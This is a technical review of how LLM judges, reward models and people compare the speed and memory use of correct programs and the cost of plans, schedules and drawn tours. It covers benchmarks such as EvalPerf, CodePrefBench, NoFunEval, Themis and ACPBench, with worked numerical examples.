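The growth rate describes how a program's running time rises with the input size n, ignoring constant factors. Doubling a large n roughly doubles the running time of a linear program and quadruples that of a quadratic one. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) inferred growth rates from measurements at many input sizes and labelled about 1.19 million solutions to 3,105 problems. Growth rates depend little on the machine, but they don't distinguish a program from one that always takes three times as long. They are also not always easy to infer. Between n = 1,000 and n = 2,000, a linear program's running time doubles and an n log n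 program's rises 2.2-fold, a difference that timing noise can hide.

### How test inputs decide the order

Suppose two programs sort a list of n items. Program Q is quadratic and takes 2n² nanoseconds. Program L takes 50n log₂ n nanoseconds, with a lower growth rate but more work per step. (The constants are invented.) The two take equal time when

2n² = 50n log₂ n, or n = 25 log₂ n

which gives a crossover at about n = 189.

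| Items in the list | Program Q | Program L | Faster program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 µs | 1.7 µs | Q, by a factor of 8.3 |
| 100 | 20 µs | 33 µs | Q, by a factor of 1.7 |
| 189 | 71 µs | 71 µs | Neither |
| 1,000 | 2.0 ms | 0.50 ms | L, by a factor of 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 20 s | 0.083 s | L, by a factor of 241 |

A tester who used only lists of 100 items would mark an evaluator wrong for choosing L, even though almost anyone would want L for large lists.

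The crossover also depends on the machine and compiler. If a better compiler makes Q twice as fast and leaves L unchanged, the programs tie at about 439 items instead. For a list of 300 items, L is 1.5 times as fast with the old compiler, and Q is 1.4 times as fast with the new one. More careful timing would not settle which program is better, because both results are correct.

Adding up running times over several inputs gives large inputs most of the weight. On 10,000 lists of 100 items, Q takes 0.20 seconds in total and L takes 0.33. One extra list of 10,000 items raises Q's total to 0.40 seconds and L's to 0.34. L now has the lower total, although Q is faster on all but one of the 10,001 lists.

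A test input's content matters as well as its size. Liu and colleagues give the example of checking whether a number is prime. Suppose one program tries every possible divisor up to the square root and another tries only 2 and the odd numbers. Given 1,000,000,006, both stop after one division because the number is even. Given 1,000,000,007, which is prime, the first performs about 31,600 divisions and the second about 15,800. Most large numbers have a small divisor, so random inputs would usually make the programs look equally fast.

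Liu and colleagues built EvalPerf with a framework they call Differential Performance Evaluation, which covers generating demanding inputs, selecting tasks, grouping solutions by speed and scoring new programs. To generate inputs, they use a method called Synthesizing a Synthesizer. They show a language model a correct solution and ask it to work out which inputs would take longest, then to write a generator that produces such inputs at any requested scale. They run the generator at scales of 2, 4, 8 and so on, test each input on the correct solutions they have collected, and stop when any solution reaches 20 seconds or 16 GB of memory.

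If only one program reaches the time limit, the tester knows which is faster but only the minimum difference in their running times. If both reach it, the tester can't tell which is faster. *How efficient is LLM-generated code?* (2024) introduces an efficiency score that accounts for these cut-offs, but a pairwise test can use a smaller input or a longer limit instead.

Running every input often takes too much computation. Rua and colleagues grouped the test inputs for 99 LeetCode problems by the kind of work they made the processor do, and kept a few per problem, 501 out of 8,063 in all. They always kept the input that used the most energy, because a program's inefficiency is clearest on the heaviest input. When they compared the smaller set with the full set on 20 combinations of problem and language, the two sets disagreed about which program was faster in 1.5% of pairs. Most of these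 reversals probably involve programs with similar speeds, so testers should use all the inputs when speeds are close.

### Reference programs: levels, human baselines and memory limits

Demanding inputs spread programs out, which allows a tester to sort them into levels. Liu and colleagues collected solutions from 21 open language models and sorted the correct ones for each task from slowest to fastest. Going down the list, they started a new level wherever the number of instructions fell sharply enough:

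(tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁) / tᵢ > 0.2 + √(10,000 / tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the instruction count of the i-th program. The second term demands a bigger drop for short programs. At a million instructions, the next program must use 30% fewer to start a new level, while at a billion, 20.3% is enough. They kept only tasks with at least four levels. The generated inputs yielded 121 such tasks, while the most demanding inputs from an existing test suite yielded 25.

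EvalPerf uses the slowest program in each performance level as a reference. It compares a new program with these references and scores it by the share of collected solutions it matches or beats. Average scores for three models varied little across four computers, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4% of the mean. The scores are stable partly because the references are widely spaced, so this result doesn't show that two similarly efficient programs would rank in the same order on different computers.

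For a pairwise test, references from different levels make well-separated pairs, since the slower one always executes at least 25% more instructions, but they can't provide pairs with smaller gaps. The tester also can't treat two programs from the same level as equally efficient. Five long programs with relative instruction counts of 100, 85, 72, 61 and 52 would share a level because each count is only about 15% lower than the one before, even though the first program executes almost twice as many instructions as the last.

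Qing and colleagues compare programs with human solutions instead. EffiBench-X contains 623 recent problems from programming competitions, in six languages. Where no human solution existed in a language, they had OpenAI's o3-mini translate one without changing its algorithm. They submitted the solutions to the original competition sites where possible and discarded any that failed. A model's correct program scores

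min(1, human time / model time)

and an incorrect program scores zero. The best of the 26 models, Qwen3-32B, averaged 62%, which the paper describes as about 62% of human efficiency. But this average includes the zeros. The model solved 70.4% of the problems, so its correct programs averaged 62.2 / 70.4, or about 88%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more problems, 79.4%, but its correct programs averaged only 60%.

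Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but correct programs from newer models still differ in speed. Rua and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code overall. On average, correct programs from the other twelve models took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long on the LeetCode problems, depending on the model, and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on ten heavier computations.

A human solution accepted by a competition site is not an optimum. Capping the score at 1 also hides any difference between two programs that both beat the human solution. To compare two programs, the tester should keep the raw times and express the gap as a log ratio, which doesn't require knowing the optimum. A single extreme value also distorts an average of log ratios less than an average of plain ratios. Liu and colleagues imagine model A producing code half as fast as model B's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one.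 The average speed ratio is 1.495, which makes A look faster. The average log ratio is −0.64, which corresponds to A's code running at about 53% of the speed of B's.

*BEST* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives memory as much attention as speed. Its 440 tasks consist of subtasks that differ in difficulty and resource limits, and experts wrote reference solutions that trade off speed and memory differently. Shen and colleagues tested 50 models and found them especially weak at reducing memory use. Expert solutions like these would be useful in a pairwise test because the better one can depend on whether the question is about speed or memory. An evaluator that always favours the faster program should fail on questions about memory.

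### Replaying comparisons on other machines

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) audited GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency to test how reliably the faster of two programs stays faster on a different machine. In these benchmarks, an AI agent edits a real software project to make it faster. Each task includes the original code and a reference patch, an earlier edit that is supposed to speed up the code, so the code before and after the patch forms a pair.

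Chen and colleagues ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors that Google Cloud introduced between 2019 and 2025. They checked whether each patch made the code faster in all twelve runs, and whether it also met its benchmark's rule for including the task. GSO, for example, generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times on each test.

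| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Patched code faster in all 12 runs | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Benchmark's own rule met in all 12 runs | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median standard deviation across runs, in percentage points | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Of the 740 tasks, 279 failed their own benchmark's rule at least once, including six that Chen and colleagues could not fully run. The failures in GSO and SWE-Perf have different causes. In most GSO pairs, the same program was consistently faster, but the speedup did not always reach the required size. A tester could use many of these pairs to ask which program is faster, but would have to treat the size of the speedup as uncertain.

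In SWE-Perf, the order was unstable for most pairs. Its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but the typical difference was close to zero. This figure counts only statistically supported improvement, so it may understate the real changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the workload is the cause, because SWE-Perf times existing unit tests, while the other two use workloads designed to measure performance.

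The audit also shows that reference patches are not optimal. Chen and colleagues looked at ten public submissions from AI agents on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that passed every replay. At least one submission matched or beat the reference patch on 384 tasks (85%), and at least one beat the original code on 449. The 85% combines the results of all ten submissions. The best single submission on GSO, from Claude Opus 4.6, reached the reference on 41% of all 102 tasks.

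These submissions could provide graded sets of programs for the same task, but many would be too close to the reference to decide which program is faster. On the median SWE-fficiency task, Claude Opus 4.6's code ran at 1.006 times the speed of the reference. Testers also need to label each task separately instead of relying on a model's overall rank. Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, and the two leaderboards differ on which submission is better in 9 of the 28 pairs.

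### A rule for admitting a pair

Reliable efficiency labels require many runs, which is one reason researchers have studied whether language models can pick the most efficient program without running the candidates, as in *How efficient is your clone?* (2026). But testing these models still requires measured labels. A pair of programs should be included in the test only if it meets four conditions.

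1. Both programs pass the same correctness tests, including on the large inputs used for timing. Otherwise one may be faster because it skips necessary work. The tests must also allow for harmless differences in output. Rua and colleagues checked rejected programs by hand and found 15 whose output differed from the reference only in formatting, letter case or the order of lines.

2. The order is the same in repeated sets of runs and on several types of machine. The tester should alternate the two programs, so that a busy period affects both, and keep the language and compiler settings the same. If the order reverses between machines, the tester can drop the pair or name the machine in the question.

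3. The difference exceeds the noise on every machine. For example, the tester might require the difference in average log time to be at least three times its standard error. With 10% noise and 25 runs of each program, this admits gaps of about 9% or more. With 1% noise, it admits gaps of about 0.9%. Pairs that fail this condition are not automatically equal in quality, since more runs might reveal a difference. A safer equal-quality pair is one program written twice with different variable names, after a check that both versions cost the same to run.

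4. The question states the measure and the workload, as in "Both programs are correct. Which takes less time to sort 100,000 random integers on this machine?" In *DUALVIEW* (2026), which includes a task of predicting a program's time and memory use without running it, the prompt gives the language model the test workload and details of the environment. Without such details, an evaluator that prefers program Q because it expects short lists has not made a mistake.

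## How well judges rank correct programs by speed and memory

In 2024, the best LLM judges picked the faster of two correct programs about 80% of the time when one program executed at least about twice as many instructions as the other. In a 2026 test with different pairs, most reward models did much worse. Less is known about memory, because existing tests base their labels on edits intended to save memory, not on measured memory use.

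### Developers and LLM judges on CodePrefBench

Liu and colleagues built CodePrefBench on EvalPerf's reference programs and used it to compare people and models directly. They recruited 18 software developers, 95% of whom had more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each of the 352 efficiency pairs, and the majority decided the verdict. The LLM judges wrote brief feedback on each pair before giving a verdict. Both groups also judged 660 pairs in which one program worked and the other had a bug.

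| Evaluator | Picked the faster program | Picked the working program |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three developers | 74.9% | 84.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.9% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 78.3% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.9% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.6% | 48.5% |

All ten of the larger models beat the developers on efficiency, but none did on correctness. The developers' 16-point lead on correctness is far too large to be due to chance. Mistral Large 2's 6.3-point lead on efficiency is less certain. It is about two standard errors if the pairs are independent, but they are not quite independent because all 352 come from just 121 tasks. The ten comparisons also share one developer score, so they are not independent evidence that the models are better on efficiency.

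Developers took longer to judge efficiency than correctness, about 9 minutes per pair compared with 6.8. They reported very high confidence in 11.3% of their efficiency verdicts and 31.8% of their correctness verdicts. They reported high confidence in all the others, although the majority chose the slower program in about a fifth of the efficiency pairs. Some developers said they could check correctness by testing the code by hand, but needed specialised knowledge to judge efficiency. Across all categories, the three developers spent a combined average of 23.4 minutes per pair, which Liu and colleagues put at $6.10 using California's minimum wage.

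An undecided verdict earns half credit, the expected score of a coin toss. The developers were right on 69.6% of the efficiency pairs, wrong on 19.8% and undecided on 10.6%, so they scored 69.6 + 5.3 = 74.9%. Half credit can underrate a cautious evaluator, who might have beaten a coin toss if forced to choose. The model of ties used for the discrimination curve gives a rough estimate of this effect, if all pairs are treated as having the same gap. The developers would have scored about 75% on efficiency with forced choices, so half credit barely lowered their score. The effect is larger on the benchmark's security pairs, where the developers called 73.9% of pairs equal and scored 59.7%. The same calculation raises that score to about 71%.

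The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained small judges on pairs of original and improved code, then tested two of them with different prompts. Removing the efficiency criterion from the prompt lowered accuracy on the efficiency pairs from 68.8% to 64.5% for the judge based on Mistral Nemo, a drop of only 15 pairs, and from 69.3% to 60.8% for the one based on Mistral-7B, a drop of 30. When a general criterion replaced the efficiency one, the scores were 70.2% and 65.3%. A developer who asks only which program is better will therefore get verdicts that give speed less weight. The lower scores don't show that the judges became worse at noticing speed, because a judge without a criterion may reasonably prefer a slower program that is easier to read.

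### What an accuracy of 81% leaves open

The programs in each CodePrefBench pair are three EvalPerf levels apart. Each level adds at least 25% to the instruction count, so the slower program executes at least 1.25³ (about 1.95) times as many instructions as the faster one. An evaluator with a threshold gap of 10% would get nearly every pair right, but Mistral Large 2 got about one in five wrong.

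The judge might make fewer of these errors as the gap between programs grows, with its accuracy rising steadily from perhaps 70% for a twofold difference to 95% for a hundredfold one. Or its accuracy might be about 81% at every gap, because it recognises some kinds of inefficiency and overlooks others, however much they slow the program. In the first case, a developer could trust the judge to reject very slow programs, but in the second, some would get through.

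The average also doesn't show how the judge would treat two programs 10% apart. Liu and colleagues excluded ties, so it doesn't show whether the judge would favor one of two equally fast programs either.

### Accuracy by size of speed-up

Seo, Baek and Hwang (2024), in *Rethinking Code Refinement*, break down one small judge's results by the size of the speed gap between programs. They trained a code model with 1.3 billion parameters to pick the faster of two versions of a Python or C++ program. The training data contained about 42,000 edits by people and 53,000 by a larger code model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B. They timed both versions three times and kept the pair only if the same version was faster each time.

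The trained judge, a small model that was close to chance before training, was right on 64.4% of 5,143 test pairs. GPT-4o, which had no special training, was right on 57.8%. On pairs with a difference of more than 10%, the trained judge scored 72.9% and GPT-4o 62.5%. Both did better on Python than on C++.

Seo and colleagues also divided the Python pairs into six groups by the size of the difference and labelled each group with a speed ratio.

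| Speed ratio | Accuracy of the trained judge |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 65.1% |
| 1.02 | 71.5% |
| 1.12 | 69.8% |
| 1.31 | 71.0% |
| 1.72 | 79.2% |
| 4.06 | 92.8% |

Interpolating on the logarithms of the ratios gives a 75% threshold of roughly 1.5, meaning one program takes 50% longer than the other. The percentages are consistent with about 193 pairs per group, which gives a standard error of around three percentage points, so the differences between the groups from 1.02 to 1.31 could easily be noise.

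The judge's 65% accuracy at the left end of the curve, where the two programs are almost equally fast, is suspiciously high. It should be close to 50%, and imperfect labels should push it closer still. Two identical programs would pass the three-run check a quarter of the time by chance, with a random winner.

One possible explanation is that the judge could often tell which version had been edited. When people edited code written by people, 37% of the edits made the program more than 10% slower and 22% made it more than 10% faster. Always choosing the original would therefore be right on about 63% of the pairs with a clear difference. The judge scored 80.4% for Python and 64.4% for C++ on these human edits. When DeepSeek-Coder edited its own code, speed-ups and slowdowns were about equally common, so recognising the edit would not have helped. On those edits, the judge scored 60.8% for Python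 and 55.8% for C++.

Accuracy was even lower when Seo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Python edits from three more models, at 58.9% for edits by CodeQwen, 53.7% for GPT-3.5 and 49.0% for Granite. This may be partly because fewer of the edits by GPT-3.5 and Granite changed the speed by more than 10%. Without accuracy broken down by speed gap for each editing model, it is impossible to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the gap.

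Training the judge to predict the speed ratio instead of the winner raised overall accuracy from 64.4% to 68.9%. The ratio distinguishes large differences from trivial ones during training, whereas a winner label is the same for a 1% speed-up and a fourfold one.

### Judging every pair in both orders

Another test, *NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), produced much lower figures because its scoring rule was much harsher. It asked 27 language models to choose the faster of two correct Python programs. The researchers took 113 pairs, each for a different problem, from an archive of programming contests and confirmed by timing that the difference in speed within each pair was statistically significant. A model scored a point only if it chose the faster program whichever program came first, so random guessing would yield 25%.

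The average score was 11.8% and the highest was 55.1%. GPT-4 scored 15.9%, even though on a separate set of pairs it identified the buggy program in both presentation orders 95.7% of the time.

A judge that always chooses the first program scores zero under this rule, so GPT-4's score doesn't mean that it preferred slow programs. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is between 16% and 58%, and would be 58% if it was right in exactly one order on all the remaining pairs. On the bug pairs, its verdicts hardly depended on the order. GPT-4 most likely chose the program in its preferred position when it saw no clear difference in speed.

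Llama-3-70B scored 54.9% on this test under the strict rule, which corresponds to an accuracy between 55% and 77%, and 76.0% on CodePrefBench. The two tests may therefore agree much more closely than their headline figures do.

Some models that failed this test could still make programs faster. Singhal and colleagues asked the same models to speed up the slower program in each pair, and counted any edit that broke the program or slowed it down as no improvement. Given a plain instruction, DeepSeekCoder-33B-Instruct achieved an average speed-up of 1.55 times, although it chose the faster program in both presentation orders on only 2.5% of the pairs.

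### Reward models in 2026

In the most recent of these tests, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026, *Themis*) evaluated more than 40 existing reward models and six of their own on five qualities of code. For speed, they used 1,309 pairs of programs. Contest submissions in C++ or Python make up 859 of the pairs, and model-written programs from EvalPerf make up 212. The other 238 come from GitHub edits that several language models classified as meant to improve running time, so their labels aren't based on measured speed.

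The table shows accuracy for four of the stronger existing models and for the smallest and largest Themis models.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
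| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% |

Athene-RM-70B had the highest speed score of any existing model, at 67.1%. Models that chose the working program almost nine times out of ten were right about speed only six or seven times out of ten. Many of them give a single score for general quality and can't follow a stated criterion, so their low accuracy on speed may partly reflect the weight they give to other qualities. A developer who uses such a model to select programs will still often get the slower one.

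The training experiments give more direct evidence that detecting errors and ranking correct programs are separate abilities. Paul and colleagues trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model on preferences of one kind at a time:

| Training preferences | Correctness | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% |
| Speed only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 66.5% |
| Memory only | 70.0% | 67.8% | 83.7% |
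| All five qualities | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% |

The model trained only on correctness preferences was very good at identifying working programs but only slightly better than chance at identifying fast ones. Adding the other kinds of preference raised its speed score by 25 points without lowering its correctness score. The weakness in existing reward models therefore seems to come largely from their training data rather than from a limit on what they can learn.

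The Themis scores may overstate how well these models would do on unfamiliar problems, because two-thirds of the speed pairs come from CodeNet, a contest archive that also supplied some of the training data. Naming the criterion in the prompt helped these models too, though less than it helped the judges in CodePrefBench. The 8-billion-parameter model's speed score fell from 83.7% to 81.1% when the prompt listed all five qualities instead of speed alone.

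Several reward models that write their scores as text, instead of producing a continuous number, did worse than chance. On speed, R3-Qwen3-14B scored 41.8% and LMUnit 20.2%. Paul and colleagues attribute such results partly to written scores being coarse. A model that rates programs out of five will often give both the same score, and the benchmark apparently counts ties as errors. Reporting ties separately would show whether these models scored slower programs higher or scored both programs the same.

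Other recent benchmarks of code reward models use human votes as labels. *BigCodeArena* (2025), for example, bases its test on about 4,700 votes. Such tests measure agreement with people, which can't show whether a reward model recognises faster code, because even a majority of three developers picked the faster program in only about three-quarters of CodePrefBench's widely separated pairs.

None of these results comes from a frontier model of 2025 or 2026 prompted to act as a judge. Judges have become much better at detecting errors since 2024, as Jiang and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro indicate, so the 80% figure for speed is probably out of date too. Repeating CodePrefBench with current models would be inexpensive, but it still wouldn't test narrow gaps or ties.

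### Memory

None of the four studies compares verdicts with measured memory use. Liu and colleagues counted instructions. Seo and colleagues measured only running time and left memory for future work. The other two include memory, but they infer from the history of an edit which program uses less.

Singhal and colleagues tested models on 51 edits to Android apps that programmers meant to reduce memory, network bandwidth or energy use. They did not run the apps, which need different devices and operating systems. Under the both-orders rule, Llama-3-70B chose the improved version in 35.3% of the pairs and GPT-4 in 18.5%. These scores combine all three resources, so there is no separate figure for memory.

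Paul and colleagues used 289 memory pairs. For 252 of them, several language models agreed that an edit on GitHub was meant to reduce memory use, and people had checked the other 37. Existing reward models generally did better on these pairs than on speed, but that may have little to do with memory. The better program in each pair is the later version of the same file, so a judge might identify it just by picking the version that looks more polished. Some edits may also have fixed memory leaks, in which case the earlier version contained an error. The model trained only on correctness preferences scored 70.1% on memory and 58.8% on speed, which fits both explanations.

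A direct test would use correct programs with measured peak memory, including pairs in which the faster program uses more memory. If the tester asks about speed and memory separately, an evaluator that picks the same program both times gets exactly one of the two answers right on each of these pairs.

### Recognising patterns or estimating costs

A judge can pick the faster program without working out how long either one takes to run. Programmers learn that some patterns, such as nested loops, are slow and others, such as calls to built-in functions, are fast. A judge that has learned the same associations will often be right.

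The mistakes that Liu and colleagues describe fit this account. In one pair, the first program's running time grew with the square root of the input, while the second's grew in proportion to the input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified this difference, but Mistral Large 2 chose the slower program because it was "straightforward". In another pair, DeepSeek V2.5 preferred a handwritten loop to Python's built-in function for counting characters, which runs optimised C code. The judge could read the loop's code but not the built-in function's.

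A third mistake is less clear-cut. One program searched a list for duplicates and stopped at the first one it found, but copied part of the list at every step. DeepSeek V2.5 cited the copying as a flaw and chose the other program. Stopping early saves a lot of time if a duplicate appears near the start of the list, but no time if the list has no duplicates. The judge's prompt did not describe the test input, so the model's choice was defensible.

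Several other results suggest that judges rely heavily on patterns in the code. Llama-3-8B could not tell working programs from faulty ones in CodePrefBench, yet it picked the faster program 71.9% of the time. It probably did not trace how the programs run, although the bugs may have been harder to see than the differences in speed. Among the Themis models, increasing the size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy by 17 points on correctness but only 5 on speed. A judge that Seo and colleagues trained only on C++ scored 57.5% on Python, 15 points below a judge trained on Python. Much of the Python judge's skill may therefore come from knowing which Python constructs are fast.

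Judges can also learn cues unrelated to speed or memory use. Liu and colleagues trained versions of their two small judges on programs with comments, then tested them on programs without any. Their accuracy on the efficiency pairs was 57.4% and 60.2%, compared with 68.8% and 69.3% for the versions trained without comments. The judges trained with comments had apparently learned to rely partly on them.

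Recognising familiar patterns helps a judge rank programs, but it fails when something else determines their speed or memory use. Three kinds of program pairs would show how much a judge relies on pattern recognition.

1. The same two programs with different workloads. The quadratic sorting program Q from the previous section is 1.7 times as fast as program L on 100 items, and L is 4 times as fast as Q on 1,000. A judge that has merely learned that quadratic programs are slow will choose L both times. A judge that estimates the cost should change its answer, provided the prompt gives the two formulas or enough detail to work them out.

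2. A slow program that looks fast. Suppose the task is to count the different values in a list. One Python program has a single loop that checks each item against a list of the values found so far. The check looks like one step, but Python scans the list each time, so 10,000 different items require about 50 million comparisons. The other program sorts the items, which takes roughly 130,000 comparisons, and then uses two nested loops to skip over repeated values. Its nested loops look slow, but together they pass over the sorted list only once. A judge that counts visible loops will choose the wrong program.

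3. The same algorithm with different amounts of work. One program might process each record once, while the other repeats the processing for a chosen share of the records and discards the duplicate results. Both have the same structure and growth rate. By changing the share, the tester can set the gap at 5%, 20% or 100% and plot a discrimination curve in which the algorithm never changes. The repetition should be spread across ordinary-looking code, since a loop that plainly does the same thing twice would become a pattern of its own.

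## How well judges compare plans, routes and schedules

Plans, routes and schedules are convenient for testing judges because a tester can score them with arithmetic, whereas a program has to be run to find out how fast it is. Most studies, however, use them to test whether models can produce good solutions. The few studies of judging suggest that people comparing two drawn tours of nearly equal length rely on visible features that can mislead them. In a 2024 test of vision-language models (language models that also accept images), the best model could reliably name the shorter of two drawn paths only when the difference in length was clear.

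### Plans with and without a removable step

Suppose a van at a depot must deliver one parcel to Ash Street and one to Birch Street. All three places lie on one road, with Ash Street 4 km from the depot and Birch Street 2 km further on. Driving costs 1 per km, and loading or delivering a parcel costs 1. The van can carry both parcels and may finish anywhere.

| Step | Direct plan | Side-trip plan | Two-trip plan |
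|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load Ash parcel: 1 | Load Ash parcel: 1 | Load Ash parcel: 1 |
| 2 | Load Birch parcel: 1 | Load Birch parcel: 1 | Drive depot to Ash: 4 |
| 3 | Drive depot to Ash: 4 | Drive depot to Ash: 4 | Deliver Ash parcel: 1 |
| 4 | Deliver Ash parcel: 1 | Deliver Ash parcel: 1 | Drive Ash to depot: 4 |
| 5 | Drive Ash to Birch: 2 | Drive Ash to depot: 4 | Load Birch parcel: 1 |
| 6 | Deliver Birch parcel: 1 | Drive depot to Ash: 4 | Drive depot to Birch: 6 |
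| 7 | | Drive Ash to Birch: 2 | Deliver Birch parcel: 1 |
| 8 | | Deliver Birch parcel: 1 | |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 18 |

The direct plan is optimal. In the side-trip plan, steps 5 and 6 cancel out, and deleting them leaves the direct plan. Removing any one step from the two-trip plan makes a later step impossible or leaves a parcel undelivered. To improve it, the planner has to load both parcels at the start and drive from Ash Street to Birch Street, an action the plan doesn't contain.

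A critic who checks whether the van could skip each step can find the waste in the side-trip plan but will approve the two-trip plan. A good critic might object at step 1 that the second parcel is still at the depot, but that critic is already working out an alternative plan as well as checking the steps of this one.

Researchers in automated planning call a plan perfectly justified if no action or group of actions can be removed without making it invalid. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), which reviews ways of removing redundant actions, notes that deciding whether a plan is perfectly justified is NP-complete. The hard part is checking groups of actions. In the side-trip plan, for example, neither step 5 nor step 6 can be removed on its own, because the next drive would then start somewhere the van isn't.

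Backward justification keeps an action if that action supplies something required by the goal or by another justified action. Both wasted drives pass this test because step 5 brings the van to the depot, where step 6 starts, and step 6 brings it to Ash Street, where step 7 starts. Action elimination, a stronger method, removes an action and every later action that has become impossible, then checks whether the plan still reaches its goal. Removing step 5 makes step 6 impossible, and without both steps the van is still at Ash Street, ready for step 7. Action elimination therefore finds the side trip, but it can't improve the two-trip plan, and neither can any other method that only deletes actions.

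If every action has a positive cost, an optimal plan is always perfectly justified. But a perfectly justified plan may not be optimal, as with the two-trip plan, which costs 80% more than the optimum.

The side-trip and two-trip plans cost the same, so they form an equal-quality pair. An evaluator that regularly prefers the two-trip plan is probably penalising visible waste instead of comparing totals. If the side trip went to a place only 1 km from Ash Street, that plan would cost 12, and an evaluator that penalised the pointless detour would choose the two-trip plan, which costs 50% more.

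Schedules can be worse in the same two ways. Suppose a workshop with one saw and one paint booth must cut and then paint two doors. Door P needs 1 hour of cutting and 4 of painting, and door Q needs 4 of cutting and 1 of painting. Cutting P first finishes both doors in 6 hours. Cutting Q first takes 9 hours, even though every task starts as early as that order allows. A third schedule cuts P first but leaves the booth empty until hour 4, and it also takes 9 hours. An inspector can spot the waste in the third schedule because door P is ready to paint while the booth is empty. The booth is also empty until hour 4 when Q goes first, but no door is ready to paint.

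A valid travelling salesman tour visits every city exactly once, so no stop can be removed. A longer tour is therefore always worse because of the order of its stops, which step-by-step checking misses.

### Language models and removable actions

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether language models can recognize removable actions. The benchmark covers seven planning skills in 13 domains, such as a ferry that carries cars one at a time, and describes every problem in text. In the justification task, the model sees a plan and decides whether one action, or two consecutive actions, can be removed, as the side trip above could be. A program can check these cases quickly, so the correct answers are certain.

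The table compares this task with validation, where the model decides whether a sequence of actions is possible and reaches the goal. The models saw two worked examples before answering. Guessing would score 50% on the yes/no questions and 25% on the multiple-choice ones.

| Model | Removable actions, yes/no | Removable actions, multiple choice | Validation, yes/no | Validation, multiple choice |
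|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.5% | 32.3% | 51.5% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 90.0% | 86.9% | 77.2% | 62.9% |
| o1-preview | 88.5% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 63.1% |

The three stronger models recognised removable actions well, and mostly did better at this than at validation. However, the two tasks are not equally hard. Validation requires following the whole sequence and, in the multiple-choice version, identifying what kind of fault it has. Some removable actions may be easy to spot, because the plans can continue for up to two actions after reaching the goal. The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Without the worked examples, GPT-4o scored 59.2% on the yes/no questions about removable actions.

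A small model can learn to recognize actions that could be removed from a plan. Kokel and colleagues trained Granite, an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions from eight domains. Its accuracy on yes/no questions about removable actions rose from 42% to 98% in the five domains left out of training.

These results measure judging, because the models assess plans that a planning program wrote. But the results cover only plans with removable steps. A model would correctly answer that no step can be removed from the two-trip plan, but that answer doesn't show that the plan is less efficient than it could be.

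### How people judge drawn tours

Most of the human evidence is about how tours look. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, showed people 30 tours of ten points, ranging from optimal to nearly 50% longer, and asked how good a figure each one made. The ratings fell steadily as the tours got longer.

Longer tours may have looked worse for other reasons, such as crossing lines, so Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2006) used 162 tours of 25 points without crossings in *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures*. The tours were 0–5%, 10–15% or 20–25% longer than the best solution a search program had found. Participants rated each tour's aesthetic appeal from 0 to 5, and the average rating again fell as length rose.

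In the published version of the paper, Vickers and colleagues report that individuals differed consistently, which the average did not show. For a figure enclosing a given area, some participants seemed to find the shortest outline most attractive and others the longest. Treating the ratings as judgments of length would make the second group look worse than chance, although nobody had asked them about length.

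An earlier drawing experiment by some of the same researchers also tested beauty separately from length. One group tried to draw the most attractive tour through a set of points, and another tried to draw the shortest. The average lengths differed only slightly, but a few people in the first group drew symmetrical or spiral figures that were much longer than the optimum.

MacGregor (2017), in *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, asked 20 volunteers which of two drawn tours was shorter. He gave them 30 pairs and ten seconds for each. Both tours in a pair connected the same 10 or 20 points, and he rotated one to disguise this. Their lengths differed by less than 2%, so that any clear preference would have to come from something other than length.

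In 20 of the pairs, one tour had at least one crossing and the other had none. The volunteers judged the tour with crossings to be longer 66% of the time. But MacGregor had chosen tours with crossings that were slightly shorter in almost every pair, so the volunteers were right only about a third of the time. In the other ten pairs, neither tour had a crossing, and the volunteers judged the tour enclosing the smaller area to be shorter 62% of the time.

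A second experiment, with 20 new participants, varied the number of crossings. Participants judged a tour without crossings to be shorter in 67% of comparisons with a tour that had one crossing and 71% with a tour that had several. When both tours had crossings, the number of crossings had no clear effect on their judgments. People apparently noticed whether a tour had any crossings but didn't count them.

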